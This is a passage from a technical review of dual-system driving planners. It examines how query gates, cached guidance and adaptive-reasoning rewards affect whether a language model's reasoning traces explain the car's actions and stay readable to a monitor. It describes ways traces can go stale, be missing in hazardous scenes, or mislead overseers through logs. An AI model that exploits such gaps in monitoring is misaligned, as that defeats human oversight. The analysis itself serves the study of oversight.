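| Driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Infraction score (1 is best) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Route deviations per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Timeouts per km | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 3.2 | not given | 11.2 |

The new planner accounts for most of the rise in route completion, from 37.0% to 82.1%. Acting at every step adds the rest and cuts red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre, but doesn't improve the driving score, which combines completion with infractions. The first and last columns are averages of two runs and the middle column is a single run, so the difference between 34.0 and 32.9 means little.

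Vehicle collisions rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre, even though collisions with fixed objects fell from 10.3 to 2.2 and lane departures from 7.9 to 1.1. This is partly because the baseline often got stuck before it met much traffic. But the rate already accounts for distance, and Li and colleagues accept that their planner drives through traffic it has not learned to handle safely. On eight routes of several kilometres in another town, it completed 85.4% of the distance against the baseline's 12.7%, yet its driving score was lower (2.96 against 5.98) because of collisions and red-light violations.

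The last two columns differ in how often the fast planner issues a new command. Both versions use the slow model's cache, and none of the runs makes the cache older or removes it, so the middle column doesn't test the effect of old guidance. The improvement from 82.1% to 94.0% comes from giving the fast planner more chances to respond to the current camera frame. This complicates monitoring because most of the extra commands come at steps where the slow model produces no new output.

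TIC-VLA tests the effect of training for delay. Its training used random delays of 0 to 10 seconds, which cover the ages in the table above. With the cache but without this training, the robot completed 26 of the 85 tasks. With the training, it completed 40, or 35 if only the information on how far it had moved was left out. Further training in simulation, also with delays, brought the total to 47. A version that stopped to wait for the slow model completed 28, so waiting for current guidance worked much worse than using old guidance after training for delay.

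SWIFT instead has the slow model compensate for the delay. Its background model learns to predict two seconds of future video, a span Wang and colleagues chose to cover the interval plus the inference time, 1.76 seconds on NAVSIM. When they shortened the span to one second, the PDMS fell from 90.7 to 89.9 with context one second old, and from 90.9 to 89.2 with context one and a half seconds old. A language model could in principle do something similar by describing what the street will look like when its text arrives, as statements like "A pedestrian could step out" already do.

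### When old guidance barely hurts the score

Several of these papers report that old guidance barely reduces performance. When AutoMoT gave its slow model images one second older than the fast planner's, the average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.322 to 0.324 metres, and the share of steps with both speed and direction labels right fell from 53.5% to 53.1%. When AsyncDriver called its language model only once per episode, it still scored more than a point higher than its fast planner alone.

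One explanation is that the guidance changes slowly. "Slow down for the van" is as useful at 20 metres as at 30, so if the fast planner follows it, a trace from a second ago still explains the action. Another is that the fast planner hardly depends on the guidance, so the guidance's age makes little difference. In that case, even a fresh trace would explain very little about the action. The score looks the same in both cases, but a monitor learns something about the car from the trace only in the first.

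AsyncDriver's figures show how easily this can be missed in a total score. With the language model running at every step, the system scored 65.00 on Hard20. GameFormer, the fast planner it builds on, scored 62.05 alone, so the language model's guidance added 2.95 points. With one call per episode, the system still scored more than 1.0 point above GameFormer, so it lost at most 1.95 points. That is up to 3% of the total score, but it could be as much as two thirds of what the guidance added. A version with an ordinary network in place of the language model scored 63.59, so part of the benefit doesn't require a language model.

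Extreme guidance to AsyncDriver's fast planner can evidently control the car. In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues replaced the route instruction with "stop" on an open road, and the car slowed from 10.65 to 1.06 metres per second within six seconds. In ordinary driving, the fast planner may arrive at nearly the same trajectory without guidance.

AutoMoT's open-loop test is weaker evidence than the tiny difference suggests. In the same paper's comparison of planners, Ego-MLP, a simple network that uses the car's own motion and no camera images, is on average 0.35 metres from the human path, against 0.32 for AutoMoT. Since a planner that cannot see the street is only 3 centimetres worse, this measure will hardly register the effect of guidance that is a second old. Collision rates separate the two planners much better (0.37% for Ego-MLP and 0.07% for AutoMoT), but Huang and colleagues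 compare only distances and labels in the one-second test.

They also replaced the pretrained slow model with an untrained one and trained the whole system on driving. The error rose to 0.36 metres, so pretraining is useful. The test doesn't show what the fast planner does without guidance, because the new slow model could also learn to pass on information.

SWIFT comes closer to an answer, although its background model uses no language. Wang and colleagues varied the age of the stored context and, at each age, tested the fast planner both with and without current images:

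| Age of context | PDMS with current images | PDMS without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 s | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| 1.0 s | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| 1.5 s | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| 2.0 s | 89.4 | 83.8 |

The right-hand column shows that the context loses value from the start. The current images make up for the loss, which is why the context appears to stay valid for a second and a half in the middle column. The context still helps, since a version trained without it scored only 87.9. The fast planner uses both the context and the images, and relies more on the images as the context gets older.

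This possibility matters most for traces. As a trace ages, the fast planner may base more of its action on current images that the slow reasoner never processed. The score then stays flat while the trace explains less of the action. Training with random delays probably strengthens this effect because it rewards the planner for correcting old guidance, which helps driving but weakens the link between the trace and the action.

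TIC-VLA offers some evidence that a fast planner can depend on written reasoning. When the researchers switched off the reasoning text, the slow model updated eight times as often, which made its guidance fresher, but the robot completed 34 tasks instead of 47. The guidance changed in both age and content, so the comparison doesn't show how much each matters. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the planner ignored the slow model's output.

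A direct experiment would stop the simulation at a given step and plan that step several times with the same current images. The only thing to change is the guidance: up to date, one second old, or taken from an unrelated scene. The researcher records how far the trajectory moves each time, and how much the guidance itself changed in that second. Comparing trajectories from the same step avoids the problem that two closed-loop runs soon end up in different situations. There are three main outcomes:

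| Change in guidance after 1 s | Trajectory with 1 s old guidance | Trajectory with unrelated guidance | What it means for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | same | different | An old trace can still explain the action |
| small or large | same | same | Even a fresh trace explains little |
| large | same | different | The planner corrects old guidance, so the trace loses value with age |

In the third case, repeating the test without current images should make the trajectory with old guidance move, much as SWIFT's score dropped.

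If the guidance is removed altogether, a planner may react badly merely because it never saw an empty input in training. This is less of a concern for FastSlow-LMDrive, whose planner sometimes trained with a cache that held only the instruction text. Li and colleagues could run it in that state on the same 32 routes to see how much of the 94% completion remains. For AsyncDriver, setting g to zero removes the guidance and leaves the rest of the equation intact, although the planner would have trained with a different g. Where the guidance is readable, editing the text is another option.

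The choice of steps matters as much as the method. On a straight, empty road, the trajectory will be the same whatever the guidance, so many such steps would make any planner look independent of its slow reasoner. Ang and colleagues found that the value of consulting the language model depends on the type of scenario, so a single average could also mislead. A useful test would report the steps before hazards separately and split them by whether the hazard was visible when the slow reasoner took its observation.

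SWIFT's closed-loop results suggest what such a split might show. The system passed 88% of the emergency-braking scenarios with current images but only 62% without them, and its context was always at least a second old. If a dual-system planner with a language model divides the work similarly, its sudden braking for the pedestrian behind the van will come largely from the fast planner's own images, while the trace in use still describes an empty crossing.

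## Deciding when to consult the slow reasoner

The gate determines when the slow reasoner runs, and therefore how old its guidance is when the car reaches the van. Developers build gates to save computation and, in some planners, to keep bad guidance away from the fast planner. They judge a gate by driving score and latency. Whenever a gate skips a query, a monitor has only older guidance to read at that step, or none.

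AsyncDriver and AdaDrive, two of the planners with the most detailed figures, pass on features instead of text. Their query rates are upper limits on how often a new trace could appear, since the slow reasoner would also have to write one at each query to reach them.

### Fixed intervals

The simplest approach is to consult the slow reasoner on a fixed schedule. AsyncDriver can run its language model every K steps and reuse the result in between. Chen and colleagues found that K = 3 cut inference time by nearly 40% and lowered the score by about 1%. A fixed schedule lets a monitor's developer work out in advance how old the guidance will be, but it does not adapt to traffic. With K = 10 and ten steps a second, if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van just after a query, the next query is nearly a second away.

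Ang and colleagues tested eight schedules on Hard20: seven values of K from 1 to 100, and no queries. They picked the best schedule for each of the 14 scenario types. Querying at every step was best in only two types, driving behind a long vehicle and starting a right turn. K = 10 was best in six types, K = 20 in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian, and K = 50 in scenes where it drives straight through an intersection with traffic lights. In scenes with high lateral acceleration, making no queries worked best. The 14 best scores average about 66.6, compared with 65.00 for querying at every step. The 66.6 average is slightly inflated because Ang and colleagues chose the schedules on the same scenes they used to score them.

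### Uncertainty and complexity

FASIONAD consults the slow reasoner when the fast planner's estimated reward is too low or too uncertain. The reward for each proposed trajectory is a weighted sum of safety, comfort, efficiency and economy. FASIONAD models the reward's uncertainty with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails.

Qian and colleagues proposed this switch in 2024 but did not report how often it fired. Their later paper, FASIONAD++, compared it with a version that ran the slow reasoner asynchronously, regardless of uncertainty. The switch cut the slow reasoner's trigger rate from 23.08% to 8.74%. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.66 to 0.69 metres, and the collision rate stayed at 0.18%. By those measures the extra runs added almost nothing, but they would have given a monitor more than twice as much text.

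An uncertainty gate fails to call the slow reasoner when the fast planner is confident but wrong, as it could be at the van. The monitor then gets no trace in the kind of scene where one would be most useful.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMPlanner*, set the query rate by how complex the scene looks. They had Google's Gemini model grade 7,503 sets of camera images on a five-level scale, then trained a small image network to predict the grade. A second version of the gate uses rules instead. It adds up the number and closeness of vehicles and pedestrians, the number of lanes, the car's speed and acceleration, and the distance to the next intersection or turn. Each grade has its own interval, from 10 to 90 steps in the densest setting, so even the busiest scenes go a full second between queries. Nothing in the list of rules represents a hidden stretch of pavement. (A single model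 can have a similar gate in front of it, like the arbiter in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026).)

The test of this gate provides little evidence for or against it, because the slow reasoner hardly affected the score. The fast planner scored 76.22 alone and 76.54 with constant querying. At their densest settings, the learned gate scored 76.50 and the rule-based gate 76.47, keeping most of that gain. Every sparser setting scored slightly below the fast planner alone, as did querying at fixed intervals of 20 and 60 steps.

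This test was open-loop because nuPlan's closed-loop simulation supplies camera images only for the first frame. For their closed-loop results, Tang and colleagues had the planner plan once and follow that trajectory for eight seconds, so a gate had nothing to schedule. Ang and colleagues list VLMPlanner's 66.66 from that test next to their own 67.28. The two scores are not directly comparable, since AsyncDriver scored 54.26 in the eight-second test and 65.00 in the standard one.

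### Learning when guidance helps

A complex scene is not necessarily one where the slow reasoner has anything useful to add. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDrive*, therefore train the gate on the difference that the language model makes. During training, the planner predicts each trajectory twice, once with the language model's features and once without. If L is the error without them and L_LLM the error with them, the gate's choice π (1 for on, 0 for off) has the loss

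L_gate = π(L_LLM + γ) + (1 − π)L, with γ = max(d − (L − L_LLM), 0)

The penalty γ discourages queries that help only a little, and Zhang and colleagues set the margin d to 0.3. Suppose the error is 1.0 without the language model and 0.9 with it. Then γ is 0.2, the total with the penalty is 1.1, and the gate learns to stay off. If the model lowers the error to 0.6, γ is zero and the gate learns to switch on. As the formula is written, the break-even point is an improvement of 0.15, half the margin.

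When the gate is on, the planner adds the language model's features to its own, scaled by the gate's confidence score θ. When the gate is off, the planner uses no language-model features, not even stored ones. The language model was active on 28% of steps on short routes and 33% on longer ones, ranging from 10% to 50% by route. On about seven steps in ten, therefore, the planner received no guidance that a trace could describe.

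Those queries seem to fall in sensible places. On two routes that Zhang and colleagues plotted, the queries cluster around turns and crossings and stop during routine cruising. The supplement to *AdaDrive* (2025) shows the language model switching on for a jaywalking pedestrian and for multi-stage navigation instructions. On short routes, the learned gate also scored 5.6% higher than a fixed schedule that queried at a quarter of the steps. But a monitor's developer would want to know the share of dangerous steps at which the language model was active, and these examples and the average score don't provide it.

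*An Adaptive Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving Framework Based on Behavior Discrepancy* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents G-VLM, which learns when to query a vision-language model from how much that model's behavior differs from a light controller's. It kept 96.8% of the driving score of constant querying while using 12.2% of the computation. A gate of this kind could bias the record of reasoning traces. If it skips the slow reasoner whenever both components would do the same thing, the traces most likely to match the action are never produced, and the remaining traces come from steps where the two disagree.

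### Query, reuse or drop

In AdaDrive, "off" means no guidance, and on a fixed schedule it means old guidance. ASSCG makes these two separate choices. Ang and colleagues start from three intervals:

- An **equivalent interval** is a period after a query in which another query would change almost nothing. Either the new guidance would be nearly the same as the old, or the resulting control commands would be.
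- An **effective interval** is the period in which the fast planner uses a piece of guidance before the next query replaces it.
- A **failure interval** is a period in which a query makes the driving worse. If J is a measure of safety, comfort and progress, then J with the query is lower than J without it by more than a set threshold.

A trace is most useful to a monitor when the effective interval, during which the planner uses the guidance, overlaps the equivalent interval, during which the guidance is still valid. If the effective interval outlasts the equivalent one, the planner is using out-of-date guidance. If it ends first, the planner made a query it didn't need.

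Ang and colleagues attribute failure intervals to misjudged distances, hallucinations caused by hidden areas, and misread local traffic rules. In their straight-driving example, guidance was harmful from step 25 to step 40, and AsyncDriver, which queried at every step, collided. With ASSCG, the planner queried only at steps 0, 22 and 89 and avoided the collision.

At each step, the gate receives three inputs. One is a compact summary of the scene, computed from the map and the recent movements of the car and other road users. Another is the cosine similarity between that summary and the stored guidance, and the last is the time since the previous query, on a logarithmic scale. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory of the drive so far, turns these into probabilities for three actions:

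- **Query** runs the language model and overwrites the stored guidance.
- **Cache** reuses the stored guidance.
- **Drop** gives the fast planner a vector of zeros in place of the guidance.

The first step of every drive is always a query, so that there is something to reuse.

### Labels and the price of a query

The right action for each step is unknown, so Ang and colleagues made approximate labels. They took 60 training scenes of each type, drove every scene with each of the eight fixed schedules, and used the actions from the highest-scoring run as the labels. If K = 10 scored highest, for instance, the gate learned to query at steps 0, 10 and 20 and reuse the guidance in between. After this stage the system scored 66.21.

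These labels are coarse, since a fixed schedule can't react to a pedestrian. A second stage refines the gate with a version of GRPO, on runs in which the gate sometimes tried other actions. The reward at step t is

rₜ = (γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) − λ · [1 if the gate queries, otherwise 0]

Here γ is a discount factor of 0.99, unrelated to AdaDrive's penalty. Φ is a running version of the nuPlan score without its progress term:

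Φ = G × (5 × TTC + 4 × Lim + 2 × Comf) / 16

TTC, Lim and Comf stand for time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. G is zero if the car is at fault in a serious collision, leaves the drivable area or drives far enough against the traffic. Progress along the route counts at the last step, with a weight of 5/16. Because γ is close to 1, the changes in Φ add up to roughly its final value minus its starting value. The total reward is therefore close to the official score minus λ for every query, apart from a constant.

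Ang and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so each query must add at least 0.1 points to the final score, on the usual 100-point scale, to offset its penalty. Querying at every step of a 150-step drive would subtract 15 points, far more than the 2.95 points by which AsyncDriver beat its fast planner. Explanations earn no reward, so a query that leaves the trajectory unchanged only lowers the total, even if it produces the only up-to-date trace before a crossing.

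### What the gate does on Hard20

With ASSCG, the planner scored 67.28 and needed 0.32 seconds per step instead of 0.80. It queried on average every 5.26 steps, or at 19% of steps. It dropped the guidance at 12% of steps and reused it at the remaining 69% or so. Simpler policies show how much the timing matters:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| No guidance (GameFormer) | 62.05 |
| Random actions in ASSCG's proportions | 62.79 |
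| One query at the start, then reuse | 63.71 |
| Query at every fifth step | 64.27 |
| Query at every step | 65.00 |
| ASSCG without the drop action | 66.71 |
| ASSCG | 67.28 |

Querying the slow reasoner at every fifth step takes the same time as ASSCG but scores three points lower. Choosing actions at random, in the same proportions as ASSCG, loses nearly all the benefit. ASSCG also outperforms constant querying on Val14, a larger set of scenes, scoring 77.78 compared with 75.41.

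The cost per query has a much larger effect on coverage than on driving:

| Cost per query (λ) | Average interval | Steps with a query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.91 | 52% | 67.25 |
| 0.0010 | 5.26 | 19% | 67.28 |
| 0.0015 | 5.69 | 18% | 66.90 |
| 0.0020 | 8.28 | 12% | 65.61 |

From the first row to the second, the share of steps with fresh guidance falls by almost two thirds and the score doesn't change. A developer who considers only score and latency will choose the second row, as Ang and colleagues did. A developer who also wants a monitor to read fresh traces has a reason to choose the first row despite the extra computation.

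Averages also hide large differences between scenario types. The scores below compare GameFormer, constant querying and ASSCG:

| Scenario type | ASSCG's query interval | No guidance | Constant | ASSCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane | 3.1 steps | 65.78 | 67.24 | 72.00 |
| Straight on at traffic lights | 3.3 | 77.24 | 64.86 | 73.00 |
| Pickup or drop-off area | 4.4 | 49.41 | 49.60 | 60.07 |
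| Waiting for a pedestrian | 4.7 | 56.16 | 54.35 | 55.00 |
| Near multiple vehicles | 9.2 | 0.00 | 5.94 | 6.15 |
| High speed | 29.3 | 71.79 | 83.28 | 84.11 |

Each type has about 20 scenes, so a single collision can move its score by 5 points, and small differences mean little. The first three rows account for more than 80% of ASSCG's improvement over constant querying. Constant querying seems to do harm at traffic lights, and ASSCG removes only part of that harm.

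The interval between queries is longest at high speed, which the benchmark defines as driving faster than 9 metres per second with little acceleration. The car therefore covers more than 26 metres between queries. Guidance helps a lot there and evidently stays useful for a long time, but a sudden hazard could arise and pass before the slow reasoner produces a new trace. In scenes with multiple vehicles, where the planner does worst, the gate queries only about once a second. That makes sense if queries rarely improve the score in such scenes, because the gate learns where guidance helps rather than where the car is in danger.

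Ang and colleagues also delayed the result of every query by three steps, and the score fell only to 66.76. They chose three steps because the slow reasoner takes about three times as long as the fast planner. But on their hardware, the gate and a query together take up to 0.82 seconds, which is eight or nine steps for a car that plans ten times a second in real time. The test shows that the gate tolerates a short delay, but not whether it would tolerate the longer delay in such a car.

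On NAVSIM the gate has a simpler task, because the planner produces only one trajectory per scene. Ang and colleagues built a system with two complete branches, a slow one with a vision-language model and a fast one with a lighter image network. The gate, which here also receives the fast branch's trajectory, chooses between the branches. It chose the slow branch in about 40% of scenes, and the system scored 91.4, against 90.8 for the slow branch alone. In the other 60% the vision-language model never runs, so it can't supply even an old trace. Harder scenes don't necessarily favour the slow branch. On NavHard, a more difficult set, it scored 26.2 alone, against 27.1 for the fast branch alone and 28.0 for the gated system.

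### Dropped guidance in the log

When the gate drops guidance, the guidance stays stored but does not reach the fast planner. A log that pairs each step with the latest guidance will therefore show guidance at 100% of steps in the Hard20 runs, although the planner used it at only 88%. The other 12% of steps are concentrated in the 45% of drives that contain a drop. In those drives, the gate withholds guidance at roughly a quarter of the steps, or about four seconds of a 15-second drive.

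The steps where the gate drops the slow reasoner's guidance can be the ones that matter most. In two further examples from Ang and colleagues, the gate drops the guidance shortly before a likely collision, and the car slows down in time. Suppose the slow reasoner had also produced the trace "continue at this speed" there. A monitor comparing the trace with the trajectory would report that the car had acted against its own reasoning, although the fast planner never received that guidance and was right to brake. If the trace had instead been "slow down for the van", an engineer would wrongly conclude that it caused the braking.

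The log needs to record the gate's choice at every step, because the planner can ignore stored guidance at one step and use it again later. It should have separate entries for "reused", "stored but ignored" and "no guidance exists". For a planner like AdaDrive, the log should also include the guidance weight θ, since guidance weighted at 0.1 explains less of an action than guidance weighted at 0.9.

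### One query for the whole drive

One of the simpler policies, querying the slow reasoner once per episode, raises a doubt about the guidance that the planner uses. AsyncDriver's own test of this policy gave only a lower limit on the gain that remains, but Ang and colleagues report an exact score of 63.71. That score keeps 1.66 of the 2.95 points (56%) that constant querying adds to GameFormer's score. Apparently, this much of the gain remains without any fresh reasoning, even when the guidance is almost 15 seconds old.

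This is an inference from three averages, and Ang and colleagues do not report it. If it is correct, much of the slow reasoner's contribution is general advice about the route or the type of scene. A trace of that advice could stay accurate for the whole drive without explaining why the car braked at the crossing.

This comparison calls for caution because the 65.00 for constant querying includes the failure intervals, so it already reflects the harm from bad guidance. The single query keeps only 32% of the gain when measured against ASSCG's 67.28, which makes well-timed fresh guidance look more valuable. The drives are also short, and guidance from one query might not stay useful for a ten-minute trip.

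Some of the remaining gain may not come from reasoning. The version of AsyncDriver that replaced the language model with an ordinary network did nearly as well as the single-query version, so extra layers and further training could explain most of the 1.66 points.

The baseline is uncertain too. The 62.05 is GameFormer's own score, but AsyncDriver's fast planner was trained further alongside the language model. With queries switched off, that planner scored 63.02 in scenes with high lateral acceleration, where GameFormer scored 49.03. At traffic lights it scored at most 70.99, against GameFormer's 77.24. A proper baseline would be AsyncDriver's average with no queries across all 14 scene types. Ang and colleagues ran those drives when comparing query schedules, but they published the no-query score only for the one type where it was the highest.

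## Skipping reasoning in scenes judged easy

When an adaptive-reasoning planner skips reasoning in a scene, it has no stored guidance to fall back on, so monitoring coverage depends on which scenes the model classifies as easy. Developers teach models this classification in several ways, and with most of them the model could still classify the crossing with the parked van as easy.

### How AdaThinkDrive learns to skip

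AdaThinkDrive sorts recorded scenes into three levels based on whether the car is near a road boundary and whether there is a critical object. A scene is Level 1 if neither condition applies, Level 2 if one does, and Level 3 if both do. Critical objects include road users ahead in the car's lane, those likely to merge into it, and those whose path will cross the car's. The paper identifies these objects partly from how traffic moves later in the recording.

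In most recordings of a crossing like the one with the van, nobody steps out. If the van is clear of the lane, it isn't a critical object either, so unless the road edge is close, the scene is Level 1 and the training treats it as simple.

The model first learns two answers for every training scene. One has a reasoning trace about road boundaries, traffic lights, relevant road users and the intended manoeuvre, followed by a trajectory. The other gives the same trajectory with the reasoning left empty. After this stage, the model can produce either kind of answer, and the training data do not favour either.

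The preference comes from reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each answer's reward is the sum of its NAVSIM score (0 to 1), up to 1 point for correct format, up to 1 point for ending close to where the human driver did, and the Adaptive Think Reward, a bonus of 0 or 1. In a scene labelled simple, the bonus normally goes to answers without a trace. It goes to answers with a trace only if they:

1. have the higher average NAVSIM score,
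2. average more than 0.9, and
3. outnumber the answers without a trace.

In scenes labelled challenging, the rule is reversed, so answers with a trace get the bonus unless direct answers meet all three conditions.

Suppose the model produces eight answers for a scene labelled simple. Three have a trace and average 0.95, and five have none and average 0.70. Reasoning clearly helped, and the first two conditions hold. The third fails because three is fewer than five, so the direct answers get the bonus. If every answer scores its group's average and the other rewards are equal, the result is:

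| | With a trace | Without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3 | 5 |
| NAVSIM score | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Bonus | 0 | 1 |
| Score plus bonus | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Advantage if there were no bonus | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The bonus reverses the signs, so the model learns to skip reasoning in a scene where reasoning improved the driving. Better driving can't offset the bonus, which is as large as the whole range of the NAVSIM score.

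The rule also makes label corrections rarer over time. Luo and colleagues sample 12 answers per scene, so at least seven need a trace before the bonus can switch. If the model writes a trace in half of its answers to a scene, this happens by chance in 39% of groups, but at 30% of answers it happens in only 4%. A hazardous scene with the wrong label may therefore never have it corrected. The majority condition presumably prevents a few lucky answers from overruling a label, and the labels prevent the model from settling on one kind of answer everywhere.

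### What AdaThinkDrive's results cover

AdaThinkDrive scored a PDMS of 90.3, compared with 88.9 for a version that always reasons and 88.3 for one that never does. Choosing when to reason probably explains only part of this improvement. In Level 1 scenes, AdaThinkDrive scored 2.2 points more than the model that never reasons, although it rarely reasons there itself. In Level 3 scenes, it scored 2.0 points more than the model that always reasons, although it nearly always reasons there too. Most of these differences must come from better answers in the same mode.

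Luo and colleagues report that the model reasons in 96% of challenging scenes and answers directly in 84% of simple ones. In their paper, "simple" always means Level 1, but "challenging" means Levels 2 and 3 in the training labels and only Level 3 in the results table. They don't say which meaning applies to the 96%. Level 3 alone seems more likely, because they plot the model's choices separately for each level. If so, the 96% excludes Level 2, which includes scenes with a pedestrian in the car's path on a wide road.

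The average time per scene gives a rough estimate of how many scenes have a reasoning trace. It was 0.68 seconds for the model that never reasons, 0.86 for the one that always does, and 0.74 for AdaThinkDrive. If the time grows in proportion to the share of scenes with a trace, AdaThinkDrive produced one in about a third of the test scenes.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

CF-VLA, the model in *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), uses no fixed levels and starts every answer with meta-actions for the next 6.4 seconds, such as "keep speed" until 0.9 seconds and "accelerate" after that. It then writes either "Action:", followed by the trajectory, or "Thinking:", followed by a short criticism of its plan, corrected meta-actions and the trajectory.

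To find scenes worth criticising, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model twice on each training scene, generating six trajectories each time. In one run the model followed its own meta-actions, and in the other it followed the correct ones, extracted from the human driver's path. They measured the error of each run as the average distance between the best of its six trajectories and the human path. They kept a scene if the model's own meta-actions led to an error of more than 0.5 metres and the correct ones led to a smaller error. A larger model then explained in at most 80 words what was wrong with the plan. This produced about 200,000 examples.

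A hard scene is therefore one where the model planned badly. This criterion is closer to what monitoring requires than distance to a road boundary. But the human driver's path is the standard for judging the plan. If the driver passed the van at a steady speed and nobody stepped out, "keep speed" counts as correct, and the model gets no example of criticising that decision.

CF-VLA reasons in a small minority of scenes. Peng and colleagues trained it in two rounds, with the second using mistakes collected from the first:

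| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without route information | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| With route information | 21.9% | 12.3% |

These rates are overall figures. The effect of difficulty appears only in a plot, where the model reasons more often as its trajectory error rises. The model rarely reasons when following another car, but does so much more often during lane changes, turns, and scenes with pedestrians or cyclists.

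The second round almost halved the number of traces, while the average error over all six trajectories fell. As with ASSCG's penalty per query, the driving results give little reason to keep the traces. But having more traces need not make the driving results much worse. In another version, with route information, the larger model wrote a criticism for every training scene with meta-action labels instead of only the selected ones. That version reasoned in 66.8% of scenes instead of 21.9%. Its best-of-six error was 0.68 metres instead of 0.67, and its average error was slightly lower. Peng and colleagues prefer the selective version because it is shorter and has the lower best-of-six error. A developer who needs traces for a monitor might well accept the extra centimetre, provided the additional traces are sound.

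CF-VLA writes meta-actions even when it skips its criticism, so a monitor can read a plan at every step. These meta-actions have the same limits for a monitor as Senna's labels, and CF-VLA writes reasons at only about one in twelve to one in five steps.

### A separate gate and the scenes it misses

AdaThinkDrive and CF-VLA make the choice while generating text, so a developer can't easily adjust it. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses a separate gate called the Arbiter, a small network that runs before the language model writes anything. The Arbiter takes features from four layers of the planner's vision encoder, which converts the camera image into numbers, and estimates the probability that the scene is complex. The planner outputs meta-actions rather than trajectories, and it writes a structured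 trace first only if that probability is at least 0.7.

The labels are stricter than AdaThinkDrive's. A scene counts as simple only if the car is cruising on a clear road or steadily following another vehicle, with no threat from the sides. A traffic light, darkness, bad weather, roadworks, a complex intersection or several road users nearby makes it complex. Training also penalises the Arbiter for giving complex scenes a low probability. The penalty's weight is 1 if the planner's direct answer would be wrong, plus 1 if that answer would break a rule such as stopping at a red light. The Arbiter therefore learns to avoid the misses that would lead to bad actions, at least in conditions like those in its training data.

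Yang and colleagues report how often the Arbiter misses a hard scene, which few papers in this field do. On their NAVSIM test set it missed 6.65% of the 428 complex scenes, or about 28. They also tested it on six sets of unusual scenes, with about 100 scenes in each:

| Test scenes | Missed hard scenes | Correct actions | Perception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM test set | 6.65% | 80.14% | 88.46 |
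| Construction zones | 16.73% | 66.84% | 79.15 |
| Night driving | 19.84% | 71.26% | 76.88 |
| Complex intersections | 20.46% | 69.38% | 75.82 |
| Dense urban traffic | 21.18% | 68.71% | 76.34 |
| Rain or snow | 33.76% | 59.72% | 68.41 |
| Traffic signs | 38.62% | 56.88% | 65.23 |

The average miss rate on the unusual sets is 25.10%, nearly four times the rate on the main set. The perception score measures how well the objects and conditions the planner identifies match the correct ones.

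Because the Arbiter outputs a probability, a developer can trade speed for coverage by moving the threshold:

| Threshold | Missed hard scenes | Correct actions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.42% | 80.22% | 471 ms |
| 0.7 | 6.65% | 80.14% | 430 ms |
| 0.8 | 12.02% | 78.56% | 416 ms |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts the misses from about 28 scenes to 15 and adds 41 milliseconds, with no change in planning accuracy. Yang and colleagues chose 0.7 because at 0.6 the Arbiter sends many more simple scenes to the slow path. The lower threshold would be better for monitoring, but they report threshold results only for the NAVSIM set, so the effect in rain or snow is unknown.

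It is unclear how many of the test scenes had a trace, because the timings don't quite fit the rest of the data. Direct answers took 402 milliseconds and answers with a trace took 520. If the Arbiter sends 93% of the complex scenes to the slow path, at least 70% of all test scenes get a trace, and the average should be at least about 485 milliseconds. The reported average is 430, which would fit about a quarter of the scenes getting a trace.

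### Whether the gate and the planner fail together

There is reason to think the missed scenes are not a random selection of hard ones. If they were, a miss rate of 6.65% or even 25% might be tolerable. But the gate and the planner both depend on what the model perceives, so if it fails to perceive a hazard, the planner won't respond to it and the gate will also classify the scene as easy. Dangerous steps would then lack a trace more often than hard scenes in general.

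The Arbiter depends directly on the planner's perception because it uses the planner's own vision features. Yang and colleagues suggest that rain and snow hide small obstacles and blur lane boundaries, and that traffic signs are often small and at the edge of the image. The two sets with the most misses also have the lowest perception scores and the fewest correct actions. Across the six unusual sets, the miss rate rises almost in a straight line as the perception score falls.

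Misses probably lower accuracy too little to explain the results, although the planner does worse without reasoning. Accuracy is 23 points lower on traffic signs than on the NAVSIM set. For misses in 39% of the scenes to cause that whole drop, reasoning would have to improve accuracy in the missed scenes by about 60 points. On the NAVSIM set, always reasoning scores only 4 points higher than never reasoning. Poor perception is a more plausible cause of both the misses and the low accuracy, but six sets of scenes can't rule out other causes, such as signs being hard to interpret even when the model perceives them.

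The totals don't show how often the two errors occur in the same scene. Take 100 hard scenes with rates like those for traffic signs, so that the gate misses 39 and the planner chooses the wrong action in 43. If the errors are independent, about 17 scenes have both, and a monitor has no trace for 39% of the wrong actions. If they overlap as much as possible, all 39 missed scenes have a wrong action, and the monitor has no trace for about 90% of them. Yang and colleagues could find out where the truth lies by counting the wrong actions separately for missed and detected scenes. (Not every wrong action is dangerous, because the measure counts any difference from the labelled one.)

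If the model skips reasoning because it failed to perceive a hazard, making it reason may not help a monitor much, because the trace can omit the same hazard. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) gives an example in which a general vision-language model, given a risky scene, answered "No unusual" and recommended keeping lane and speed. A monitor comparing that answer with the car's steady path would find no mismatch.

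### Looking again

*DriveAgent-R1* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that always writes a reasoning trace, which makes it possible to separate a lack of reasoning from a lack of information. In scenes it classifies as easy, the planner reasons in text about the front camera image. In other scenes, it can also call visual tools that fetch another camera view, enlarge part of the image, estimate distances or detect objects in 3D. If the planner wrongly classifies a scene as easy, a monitor loses the evidence these tools might have provided but still has a trace to check.

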